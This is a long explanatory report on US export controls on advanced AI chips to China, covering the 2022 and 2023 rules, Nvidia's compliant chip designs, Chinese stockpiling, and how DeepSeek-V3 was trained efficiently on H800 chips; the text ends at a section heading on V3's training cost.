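# US Chip Export Controls on China as a Test of Denying AI Capability

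## What the controls restrict and what would count as success

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut off most sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the controls in October 2023 and December 2024, loosened part of them in 2025 and extended them in November 2026. The policy is an attempt at denial, which means keeping a rival from a capability by withholding an input it needs. Here the capability is advanced AI and the input is computing power, or "compute", which can mean either a stock of chips or the number of calculations that go into training a model. China has money, good engineers and a long-standing plan to make its own semiconductors, so it is about as hard a target for denial as there is likely to be.

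### Why compute is the target

Developers train an AI model by running it on vast amounts of data and adjusting its internal numbers. More of this computation, or compute, has tended to produce better models. A model's prediction error falls along a smooth curve, known as a scaling law, as its size, data and training compute grow. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months, growing 350-million-fold in 13 years. The compute that a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up the difference by buying more chips, so a country with only a few of the best chips can still have too little compute.

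Trained models also need compute to answer users' requests, a process called inference. This takes perhaps a few dozen chips for one copy of a model and thousands for a popular service. Google estimated that inference accounted for 60 percent of the energy it used for machine learning between 2019 and 2021. A chip shortage can therefore leave a developer with a weaker model, or with a good model that it cannot offer to many people.

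Data, algorithms and skilled people also matter, but they are harder to withhold than chips. Anyone can easily copy a published method, and Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s. Chips are physical objects, so officials can count them, whoever holds them can deny others access, and two users cannot use the same capacity at once. Large clusters are also hard to hide, since 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw more than 25 megawatts.

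### The supply chain and its chokepoints

An AI chip is a processor built for the large parallel calculations that train and run models. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides production into design, fabrication and packaging. The American company Nvidia leads in design. By the end of 2025, it accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66 percent of the AI computing capacity in use, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. Nvidia sends its designs to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates nearly all the world's AI chips, including those of Google, Amazon and AMD. China's Huawei, which has a separate manufacturing chain, supplied roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025.

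Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of it, and TSMC joins memory and processor in one package. All these manufacturers depend on lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light (EUV). Each costs over $100 million. The Dutch government blocked China's first purchase under American pressure, according to AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser features.

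According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the tightest point in this chain was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, and memory after that. By the second half of 2025, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon were buying nearly all the available HBM. Chinese chip designers would have had to outbid them even without a US ban, so not every Chinese shortage results from the controls.

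Nvidia and Micron are the only American companies at these chokepoints, so Washington depends on allied governments or on laws that reach abroad. Some chokepoints are also easier to guard than others. *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, notes that chipmaking machines are heavy, are produced in small numbers and need experts to install and maintain them, while factories make chips by the million and smugglers can easily hide them. This suggests that controls on the machines should hold better than controls on the chips.

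### How an export control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the rules and keeps a list of goods whose export it restricts. Its October 2022 rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), added entries for advanced chips (3A090) and computers that contain them (4A090), each with performance thresholds. Anyone who wants to send a listed item to China, or transfer one within China, needs a licence. BIS reviews most such applications under a "presumption of denial", which means it refuses them unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. Listing therefore falls short of a ban, and an administration can make the same entry strict or lenient by changing how it treats applications.

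Other provisions depend on the use or the user. A supplier needs a licence for goods it knows will be used in a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips, and American citizens need one to help such a plant even when the equipment is foreign. The Entity List names organisations that US officials have reasonable cause to believe act against American security or foreign policy interests. Suppliers need a licence to sell these organisations goods that would not otherwise require one. A committee of several departments adds names by majority vote but can remove them only by unanimous vote.

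Most AI chips never pass through the United States, so these tools would not cover them without the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, US law covers a chip made in Taiwan if it meets the performance threshold, the seller knows it is going to China, and either the chip or the major equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of specified American software or technology. The sale then needs an American licence, even if neither buyer nor seller is American. BIS applied another version of the rule, based on the customer's identity, to 28 Chinese organisations on the Entity List, including national supercomputing centres and the AI company SenseTime.

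In November 2026 the agency extended its controls from chip sales to remote use. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes a new licence requirement for advanced chips in data centres anywhere that provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or with a Chinese ultimate parent.

These legal restrictions depend on someone being able to check what happens to a chip after its sale, detect its diversion through a third country and stop a barred customer from renting equivalent computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of technical enforcement methods, notes that the controls themselves provide none of these abilities.

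### The declared aims

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, set out the goal three weeks before the first rule. He said the United States had previously followed a "sliding scale" approach that required it to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He also cited the measures against Russia as evidence that export controls could impose costs on an adversary and, over time, degrade its forces.

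BIS gave a more military purpose in the rule itself. It wrote that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and watch its own citizens. In its announcement, quoted in Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS spoke of limiting China's ability to "both purchase and manufacture" certain high-end chips with military applications.

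In a 2026 interview, The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*, Alan Estevez, who ran BIS when the controls began, said officials wanted both to slow China's military AI and to keep the gap with China as large as they could. They never expected the gap to be huge. In this account, controls delay China, but they become less effective as it finds ways around them and stop being useful once it can make something as good.

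These statements combine aims that require different evidence. A few thousand smuggled processors would defeat the aim of keeping China from having any advanced chips. If the aim is to slow China down, smuggling matters only to the extent that it restores the pace China would have kept without the controls. The American lead also depends on American progress, so it can widen because American firms speed up while the controls do nothing, and it can shrink while the controls are working.

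The military purpose fits none of these neatly. Sastry and colleagues caution that specialised military AI may need little compute, so a policy that holds back China's largest models could have little effect on its weapons programmes. BIS argued in 2022 that China's policy of merging civilian and military research makes it hard to tell which chips will end up in weapons. That supports restricting chips broadly, but it does not show that military uses depend on large numbers of them.

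The aims have since become less settled. *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, found it unclear whether the Trump administration meant the controls as a bargaining chip in trade talks, a source of revenue or a way to keep the American lead. Two months later, the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) listed the desired end state among unresolved policy questions. Sullivan's own view had become conditional by then. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* reports a January 2026 article in which Sullivan and Tal Feldman wrote that much of the decision depends on whether AI is accelerating towards superintelligence or heading for a long plateau. A one-year lead is worth far more if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence.

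### Four yardsticks

The simplest measure of success is whether controlled chips still reach China. This tests possession directly, but few specialists count every leak as a failure. In The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, Rasser, an analyst who favours a firm line on chip sales, concedes that no regime is leakproof and asks only that evasion be costly, risky and small in scale. A count of smuggled chips therefore means little unless it is compared with the number China needs.

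That leads to the second yardstick, how much compute China has. Chips differ so much in speed that a plain count misleads, and analysts convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e), after the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives the method:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as 2.3 million H100 equivalents (H100e). This conversion uses the chips' specified speeds, but real performance also depends on memory and on the links between chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that includes those factors, while 8-bit compute had grown 2.6-fold.

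The size of the American lead depends partly on the unit used to measure it. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States at the end of 2025 and 4.6 million in China, a ratio of about three to one. Epoch AI, which measures computing power, finds that 72 percent of the total since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, or seven to one. The dates and methods differ, but the ratios also differ partly because American chips are faster on average. CSIS also doubts that national totals are the right comparison. It argues that the important question is whether China can gather enough chips in one place for a single laboratory to match the American leaders, and it judged that China probably could at the 100,000-chip scale of the largest American clusters of the time. If one model comes to need millions of chips, as CSIS expects by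 2030, China's national total will become a constraint.

The third measure is capability lag, the time between a US model reaching a level of performance and the first Chinese model matching it. It comes closest to the lead that Sullivan described, but it has many causes besides chips. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given result. A laboratory can also train its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which is called distillation, and so benefit from the compute used to train the stronger model. A model's release date also doesn't show how many people its developer can serve.

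The last measure is the extra cost and time that China bears. Estevez told The Wire China that Chinese firms have to link inferior chips in more complicated ways, with weaker software and higher power bills. A government that cares enough will pay for this, so the cost can be high even while the lag stays short. The controls also cost the United States money. Triolo, a critic of the policy, cites a New York Fed study in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that found significant costs for the American firms whose technology the controls protect. He also complains that nobody did a cost-benefit analysis in 2022. Estevez recalls a checklist that covered the effect on industry and the likely retaliation, which is less than a full cost-benefit analysis.

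Measures like these can give different results and all be correct. For example, a country can be short of chips overall and still have enough for a few good training runs. In July 2025, AI Frontiers judged that the controls had severely hindered Chinese chipmaking and kept Chinese hardware out of data centres abroad, but had not seriously slowed the improvement of Chinese models.

### What would have happened anyway

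Each of these readings requires an estimate of where China would stand had the United States done nothing. Critics attribute the surge in Chinese chip investment after 2022 to the controls. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, which supports the controls, counters that Beijing set up its national semiconductor fund in 2014 and wrote self-sufficiency into its industrial plans from 2015. The drive for self-sufficiency therefore began before the controls, but Triolo claims that the controls sped it up, and these dates don't rule that out.

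AI Frontiers considers what would have happened without American pressure. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and probably many more after it. State money would have followed, Western competitors would have cut investment as their profits fell, and SMIC might now be second only to TSMC in advanced AI chips. The first step is well founded, since the sale was under way. The later steps are less certain, because owning EUV machines does not guarantee mastery of them. Intel has them and remains far behind TSMC.

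Timing complicates the estimate further, because chips remain useful for years. Epoch AI found that a median of 3.9 years passed between the release of a leading AI chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. A Chinese laboratory that bought chips well before a ban could keep training competitive models long after it, so comparing Chinese and American models in those years would show little of any effect the ban might eventually have.

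## The 2022 and 2023 chip rules, the chips built to fit them, and stockpiling

BIS had to define "powerful" in numbers to restrict only the most powerful chips, and Nvidia could use those numbers to work out exactly what it could still sell. BIS wrote one definition in October 2022 and replaced it a year later. Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fit the first definition and the H20 to fit the second, and Chinese companies bought roughly 1.7 million of the three chips combined.

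### The October 2022 test and how Nvidia passed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 2022 rule required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. First, a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of each operation, had to be at least 4,800. Second, the chip had to be capable of exchanging data with other chips at a combined rate of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions of every connection except those to memory.

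Bit length is the number of binary digits a chip uses to represent each number in a calculation. Most AI chips perform about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, so multiplying speed by bit length gives much the same score at either precision. For example, 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and 300 trillion 16-bit operations per second both score 4,800. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores 4,992. Its link runs at 600 GB/s. BIS had in effect set both thresholds at or just below the A100's specifications.

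The link between chips matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once. Each chip works on part of the model or part of the data, and the chips exchange results at every step, so a slow link leaves the processors waiting. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) points out that keeping China from joining chips into supercomputers was a stated goal of the controls.

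A chip needed a licence only if it met both conditions, so Nvidia made versions of the A100 and its successor, the H100, for China that did not meet the second. These chips, the A800 and H800, had almost the same calculating speed as the originals, but Nvidia cut the link to 400 GB/s, from 600 on the A100 and 900 on the H100. Nvidia had to make sure customers could not reverse the cut, because the rule also covered chips "programmable to have" the faster link. The wording was meant to cover limits that software could remove. In 2024, for example, a startup called Tiny Corp released altered software for Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card that restored a direct chip-to-chip connection Nvidia had switched off.

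A slower link between chips causes delays only when the processors have nothing else to do while they wait for data. Engineers can reduce these delays by having chips exchange less data or by sending data while the next calculation runs. The ChinaTalk newsletter's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the A800 and H800 as barely downgraded and blames the design of the rule. H800s were on sale for nearly seven months before Washington blocked them, according to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, and the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek later used them to train models that alarmed American officials.

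### The October 2023 replacement

BIS announced a new definition on 17 October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) wrote that it had learned of chips outside the first rule that offered nearly the same ability to train AI models. It dropped the link test altogether and relied on two measures of the chip itself:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

Performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres

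MacTOPS is the peak number of combined multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, which is where the 2 comes from. Manufacturers' published speeds normally count both operations, so TPP is the published speed times the bit length. If a chip scores differently at different precisions, the highest score counts. The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. A data-centre chip falls into one of two tiers, or neither, depending on the two measures.

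| Tier | A chip falls in it if | Sale to China |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | TPP is 4,800 or more; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is 5.92 or more | Needs a licence, which BIS presumes it will refuse |
| Lower | TPP is from 2,400 to just under 4,800 and density is from 1.6 to just under 5.92; or TPP is 1,600 or more and density is from 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Allowed if BIS, given 25 days' notice, does not object |

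The density limit keeps chipmakers from getting around the TPP limit by selling several small chips in place of one big one. The H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of about 19.4. If Nvidia had split the design into four smaller chips, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the 4,800 limit. But speed and area would have shrunk in proportion, so each chip's density would still have been 19.4, well above the limit of 5.92. To escape the density limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the H100 into ten pieces, each with a TPP below 1,600.

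The H800 has the same TPP as the H100, so the new rule covered it regardless of its link speed. The A800, with a TPP of 4,992, also exceeded the threshold. Nvidia (2023) told investors that the rule covered both chips, along with the A100, the H100, two other data-centre chips and the RTX 4090. It also said the licence requirement now extended beyond China to countries such as Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, through which BIS feared chips were reaching China.

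The H20 was Nvidia's answer. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is 32 points below the 2,400 line. The other lower-tier test covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20's die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, which gives it a density of about 2.9. On a die smaller than 740 square millimetres, the same speed would have put it in the lower tier. The H20 therefore passes partly because Nvidia used a die as large as the H100's to deliver about 15 percent of the H100's calculating speed.

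With a die of that size, Nvidia could have doubled the H20's speed and stayed in the lower tier of controls, which began at the 2,400 line. To sell a chip in that tier, Nvidia needed only to notify BIS and give officials 25 days to object. It did not have to notify them about chips below the line.

### What the H20 kept

Neither rule measured how fast a chip could read its own memory, and Nvidia did not reduce that speed on the H20. The chip has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and reads it at about 4 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes and about 3.35 terabytes per second for the common version of the H100. Because BIS had dropped the link test, Nvidia also gave the H20 the full 900 GB/s link that it had removed from the H800.

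Memory speed matters most when a trained model answers users. A language model produces its answer one token, or word fragment, at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights, its internal numbers, from memory. A 16-bit weight occupies two bytes and is used in one multiplication and one addition, so the chip performs about one operation per byte it reads. In the time it takes to read a byte, an H100 could perform about 295 operations and an H20 about 37. Both processors are therefore idle most of the time when serving a single user, and the H20 produces text slightly faster than the H100 because its memory is faster.

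Companies avoid this waste by answering many users at once, so that one reading of the weights serves them all. The number of operations per byte rises with the number of users, and beyond about 37 users the H20's processor becomes the limit and the H100 is faster. But the chip must also store and reread a separate record of the text so far for each conversation, and that record grows with every token.

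From late 2024, developers released reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. One question could now take thousands of tokens instead of hundreds, and the model had to reread a longer record to produce each one. Both effects put more of the load on memory. ChinaTalk judges the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving users. That seems right for long texts and small groups of users, but too generous for a large service answering short questions. When Washington restricted the H20 as well in April 2025, it cited the chip's memory and link bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies stockpiled billions of dollars worth of Nvidia H20 GPUs*. Neither counted towards the 2023 thresholds.

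In the totals that follow, an H20 counts as 0.15 H100-equivalents, but it could be worth several times that to a company that mainly wants to run a chatbot.

### Buying ahead of the rules

Chinese companies could see that the rules were likely to tighten, and they bought chips in anticipation. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $1 billion of A800s, about 100,000 chips, for delivery that year and another $4 billion of Nvidia chips for 2024 (relayed in Inquirer Technology, *China's internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips*, 2023). Some of this was ordinary demand, since ChatGPT had set off a race to build chatbots, and it is hard to say how much the companies bought because they feared a ban.

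ChinaTalk estimates what China bought legally, using Epoch AI's data:

| Chip | When China could buy it freely | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 197,789 | 62,363 |
| A800 | Until October 2023 | 121,077 | 38,175 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 116,423 | 116,423 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 1,495,352 | 223,658 |

These figures are less exact than they look. The A100's Chinese share is the least certain number in the table because Nvidia sold that chip worldwide. Nvidia made the other three chips for China, so they are easier to trace through its accounts.

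How much a buyer can stockpile depends on how much warning it gets. BIS published the first rule on 7 October 2022 and applied the chip thresholds two weeks later. Companies complained that they needed more time to work out how to comply. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking tools and stockpile parts for future supercomputers.

The 2023 rule was due to take effect on 17 November, a month after it was announced, and Nvidia tried to ship more chips to China before then. It had already filled its Chinese orders for 2023 and was trying to deliver some of the 2024 orders early, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Lim (2023) in *Nvidia wobbles on fear U.S. export rules could force it to cancel*. The 2024 orders were worth more than $5 billion. On 23 October, six days after the announcement, the government told Nvidia that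 the rule applied immediately to its data-centre chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023) reported. The shortened notice probably kept many H800s out of China.

The H20 shows that buyers can anticipate a restriction from public discussion as well as from official notice. Gupta and colleagues wrote in November 2024 that people were already discussing the H20 as the next chip to restrict, and they expected this discussion to cause stockpiling. Buyers had at least five months to stockpile before the restriction came in April 2025. Early that year, Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent placed very large orders, though reports disagree about the size. TechNode's *Chinese tech giants secured NVIDIA H20 shipments worth billions* (2025) cites a Nikkei Asia report of $12 billion for a million chips, several billion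 dollars' worth of which arrived before the restriction. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese tech giants boosted Nvidia GPU purchases by 4x to 6x* repeats a figure of more than $16 billion for Chinese companies as a whole.

The $16 billion figure probably describes orders more than deliveries. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts all Chinese imports of the H20, from its introduction in 2024 until the restriction, at almost $18 billion, or around 220,000 H100e. If $16 billion worth had arrived in the first months of 2025, hardly any could have arrived in 2024. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion on H20 stock that it could no longer sell, so the restriction did stop a large quantity from reaching China, though only after about 1.5 million chips had arrived.

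### How long a stockpile lasts

A Chinese laboratory can keep using the chips it installed before a ban, so the ban starts to hurt it only as competitors elsewhere add chips that it cannot buy. How soon that happens depends on how fast chips improve and how fast developers' needs grow.

Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the first of these from the mid-2000s to 2025. They found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. If that continues, a chip that was the best available when its owner bought it will compare with the newest chip as follows:

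Relative speed after *t* years = 2^(−*t* ÷ 1.43)

A one-year-old chip has about 62 percent of the speed of the newest chip, a three-year-old chip has 23 percent, and a five-year-old chip has 9 percent. Memory bandwidth has improved much more slowly, doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years, so a three-year-old chip still has about 54 percent of the newest chip's bandwidth. A stock of H20s, which companies value mainly for their memory, should therefore stay useful longer than a stock of H800s bought for training.

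The computing needs of large AI models grow faster than chips improve. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite estimates that these needs double every 6 to 10 months. A laboratory that owned four times as many chips as it needed for a leading model on the day of a ban could therefore keep pace for 12 to 20 months, the time two doublings take. Better algorithms would extend that period, as would running the same chips for longer on each model. Breakdowns would shorten it, since the laboratory could not legally replace a failed chip with another of the same kind.

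This calculation gives a shorter life than the median of 3.9 years that Epoch AI found between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it. Both figures can be right because developers outside China can keep adding chips of an old type for as long as they can buy them. The H800 would remain in use for frontier training until about 2026 if the median is counted from the H100's release in 2022. But a Chinese laboratory would have only the H800s it held in October 2023, plus whatever it could obtain by other means.

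China's stockpile quickly became a smaller share of the world's AI compute. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026, and all the H20s that China had bought came to about 1.5 percent of that compute. By then, the H100 itself brought in less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, which leaves out smuggled chips, also found that Chinese companies' share of the world's AI compute had fallen over time. The stockpile therefore gave China time, probably one to three years for training, but it could not have kept China level for much longer.

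### Whether thresholds can keep up with designers

Gupta and colleagues think this approach is a losing strategy. Manufacturers have a strong financial incentive to build chips that fall just short of any threshold, as Nvidia did again with the RTX 4090D, a version of its gaming card cut down to fit the 2023 rule. Better software also keeps increasing what a chip of a given speed can do. The government can respond by lowering the threshold, at growing cost to American companies, but the same problems then recur.

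Their main evidence is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that Tencent released in November 2024 and that scored well against Meta's Llama 3.1 and other open models. Tencent states in its documentation that it trained the model on H20s. Gupta and colleagues examined the training code and ruled out AMD's chips, Nvidia's older ones and its gaming cards, but the code would look the same for an H20 as for an A100 or H100. The identification therefore depends on Tencent's statement, which there is little reason to doubt, since Tencent had openly named the A100 as the chip it used for an earlier model.

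What the case proves is less clear. Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance. That cannot refer to calculating speed as the rule measures it, because a chip with three-quarters of the H100's TPP would score nearly 11,900 and need a licence. The H20's TPP is actually 15 percent of the H100's. This makes Tencent's result more impressive, but it also means that Tencent needed far more chips or far more time than it would have with H100s, and the paper gives neither number. The techniques credited in the paper include activating only part of the model for each token, calculating with 16-bit numbers and splitting the model across many chips, all of which American developers use too. These techniques help China reach a given level of capability with weaker chips, which matters if the aim is to keep it below that level, but they do little to close the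 gap with a rival that has the same techniques and better chips.

The 2023 revision also counts against the claim that thresholds always trail. It closed the loophole that had allowed sales of the H800, and it cut the TPP of the fastest chip that Nvidia could freely sell to Chinese data centres by 85 percent, from about 15,800 to 2,368. A fixed threshold also becomes stricter over time, because the permitted chip stays the same while the best chip improves. The H100 was 6.7 times as fast as the H20. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6-fold by 2026, before a policy change that could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

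Gupta and colleagues make a stronger case about the features that BIS did not measure well. The 2022 rule treated a fast link between chips as essential to training, but it mattered less than officials had supposed. The 2023 rule measured computing speed properly but left out memory, just before reasoning models made memory more valuable. Each time, the government took more than a year to act, and Chinese companies bought chips in the meantime.

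Both rules also limited individual chips but not how many China could buy. China bought about six times as many H20s as A800s and H800s combined, and ended up with more total calculating speed from the H20s, although each was weaker. The H20s cost much more for the speed they provided, at about $82,000 per H100-equivalent on Epoch AI's figures, compared with about $32,000 for A800s at the prices in the August 2023 orders.

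## DeepSeek-V3 and R1, trained on chips made to fit the rules

DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company founded by Liang Wenfeng, released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and a reasoning model built on it, DeepSeek-R1, a month later. Both came close to leading American models on many tests. DeepSeek had trained them mainly on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 rule. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost about $600 billion in market value as investors reacted with alarm (Kahn 2025, *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*). Many people concluded that clever engineering could replace the chips Washington was withholding. DeepSeek published its methods in unusual detail, so outsiders can assess how far that is true.

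### Doing less arithmetic for each token

A conventional or "dense" language model uses all its parameters, the numbers learned in training, to process every token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. Its architecture, a mixture of experts, replaces the large processing block in most layers with many small ones called experts. A function called the router scores 256 experts for each token and picks the top eight. One more expert processes every token. The model can spread its knowledge over all the experts while doing only as much arithmetic as a much smaller model.

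Routers tend to favour a few experts, which overloads the chips that hold them while other chips sit idle. Earlier designers discouraged this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a different method, which adds a small bias to each expert's score. After every training step, the bias is lowered for overloaded experts and raised for underused ones.

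Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, a paper by DeepSeek's engineers, compare the model with two dense ones:

| Model | Parameters | Used per token | Training operations per token | Memory per token of conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 250 billion | 70 KB |
| Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B | 72 billion | 72 billion | 394 billion | 328 KB |
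| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 2,448 billion | 516 KB |

V3 needed about a tenth as many operations per token as Llama. An H100 is 6.7 times as fast as an H20, the chip that Nvidia made for the 2023 rule, so in this comparison the choice of architecture mattered more than the difference between the two chips. The comparison favors V3, though, because Llama was unusually large for a dense model. V3 needed only 37 percent fewer operations per token than Qwen.

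### Saving memory

V3 also shrinks the record of the conversation that a chip has to reread for each new token. Standard attention, the mechanism that relates a token to earlier ones, stores two sets of numbers for every token, called keys and values. V3 uses latent attention, which compresses the token's internal representation *h* into one short vector *c* and derives the keys and values from that:

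c = W₁ × h

keys = W₂ × c

values = W₃ × c

The *W*s are grids of numbers that the model learns in training. Only *c* stays in memory, along with a short key that marks the token's position. A conversation of 100,000 tokens therefore takes about 7 gigabytes, compared with 52 for Llama. This memory saving did little for V3's main training run, but it makes the model much cheaper to run. V3 can also predict the token after next and then check the prediction. The prediction is right 80 to 90 percent of the time, and Zhao and colleagues report that this makes text generation 1.8 times as fast.

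DeepSeek saved memory and time in training by using 8-bit numbers for most of the large multiplications, where most developers used 16-bit ones. An 8-bit number takes half the space, and the chip can in theory process twice as many per second. But an 8-bit format can represent at most 256 distinct values. Engineers scale each block of numbers so that the largest fits, so a single very large number can push the rest towards zero. DeepSeek scaled its numbers in small groups, 128 at a time for the data passing through the model, so that an outlier would affect only its own group.

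The H800 also adds up 8-bit products with only about 14 bits of precision, which produced errors of nearly 2 percent in one DeepSeek test. The engineers worked around this by moving the running total to more precise circuits after every 128 products. They also kept the most sensitive parts of the model, including attention and the router, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training error stayed within 0.25 percent of the error in a 16-bit run.

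### Hiding the slow link

A mixture-of-experts model needs less calculation but more communication between chips. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers, so the chips constantly had to send tokens to other servers and back. Without countermeasures, they would have spent about as much time communicating as calculating.

NVLink, the link that Nvidia had slowed, connects the eight chips inside a server. Servers exchange data over a separate network. Zhao and colleagues put the H800's NVLink at about 160 gigabytes per second in practice, counting one direction, and the network at about 40 for each chip, so the network was the tighter bottleneck even after Nvidia's cut.

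DeepSeek designed the model around this difference. The router can send each token to experts in at most four servers. The sending chip transmits one copy of the token to each of those servers, and NVLink passes it on to the right chips. Without this limit, a token's eight experts could be in eight servers, requiring eight network transfers instead of at most four. DeepSeek also sent tokens out in 8-bit form, which halved that part of the traffic.

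The engineers then arranged for the remaining traffic to move while the chips were calculating. They divided V3's layers into 16 stages on different chips. Each batch of data passes forwards through the stages to produce predictions, then backwards to work out how to correct the parameters. DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, feeds batches in from both ends of this pipeline. A chip usually has one batch going forwards and another going backwards, so it can calculate with one while the other is in transit. This overlaps nearly all the communication with calculation, but requires a second copy of the parameters. DeepSeek also had to set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle traffic. Chips were still idle for about two seconds of each 20-second training step, mostly while the pipeline filled and emptied.

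The slow NVLink hampers tensor parallelism most, because it splits a single multiplication across several chips, which must then combine their results repeatedly in every layer. DeepSeek had saved enough memory to train without tensor parallelism, so the 2022 rule had limited the one feature of the chip that DeepSeek could largely design around.

### How much compute V3 took

Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, belong to the forward pass, and the backward pass takes about twice as many. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens:

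6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The company reports that the work took 2.788 million H800-hours on a cluster of 2,048 chips, which comes to about 57 days. Each chip therefore averaged:

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ (2.788 million × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion operations per second

The H800's peak speed with 16-bit numbers is about 989 trillion operations per second, so utilisation was about 33 percent. That figure is too low, because the main training phase took only 2.664 million of the hours and the rule of thumb leaves out the arithmetic of attention. Including attention brings the total to 250 billion operations per token. With both corrections, utilisation was 39 percent, the same as Zhao and colleagues measured on the cluster. All these numbers come from DeepSeek, so the match shows that they are consistent but cannot replace an outside audit. However, anyone can count the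 parameters of the published model, and DeepSeek could not have hidden a much longer run without also misreporting its tokens or its speed. Against the H800's 8-bit peak, which is twice as high, utilisation was below 20 percent, so there was plenty of room for improvement.

DeepSeek's training run used fewer than 2 percent of the about 116,000 H800s that Chinese companies had bought. At the same utilisation, about 14,000 H20s, less than 1 percent of those China bought, could have completed the run in the same time. Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule could have prevented a training run of this size.

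### What $5.6 million paid for

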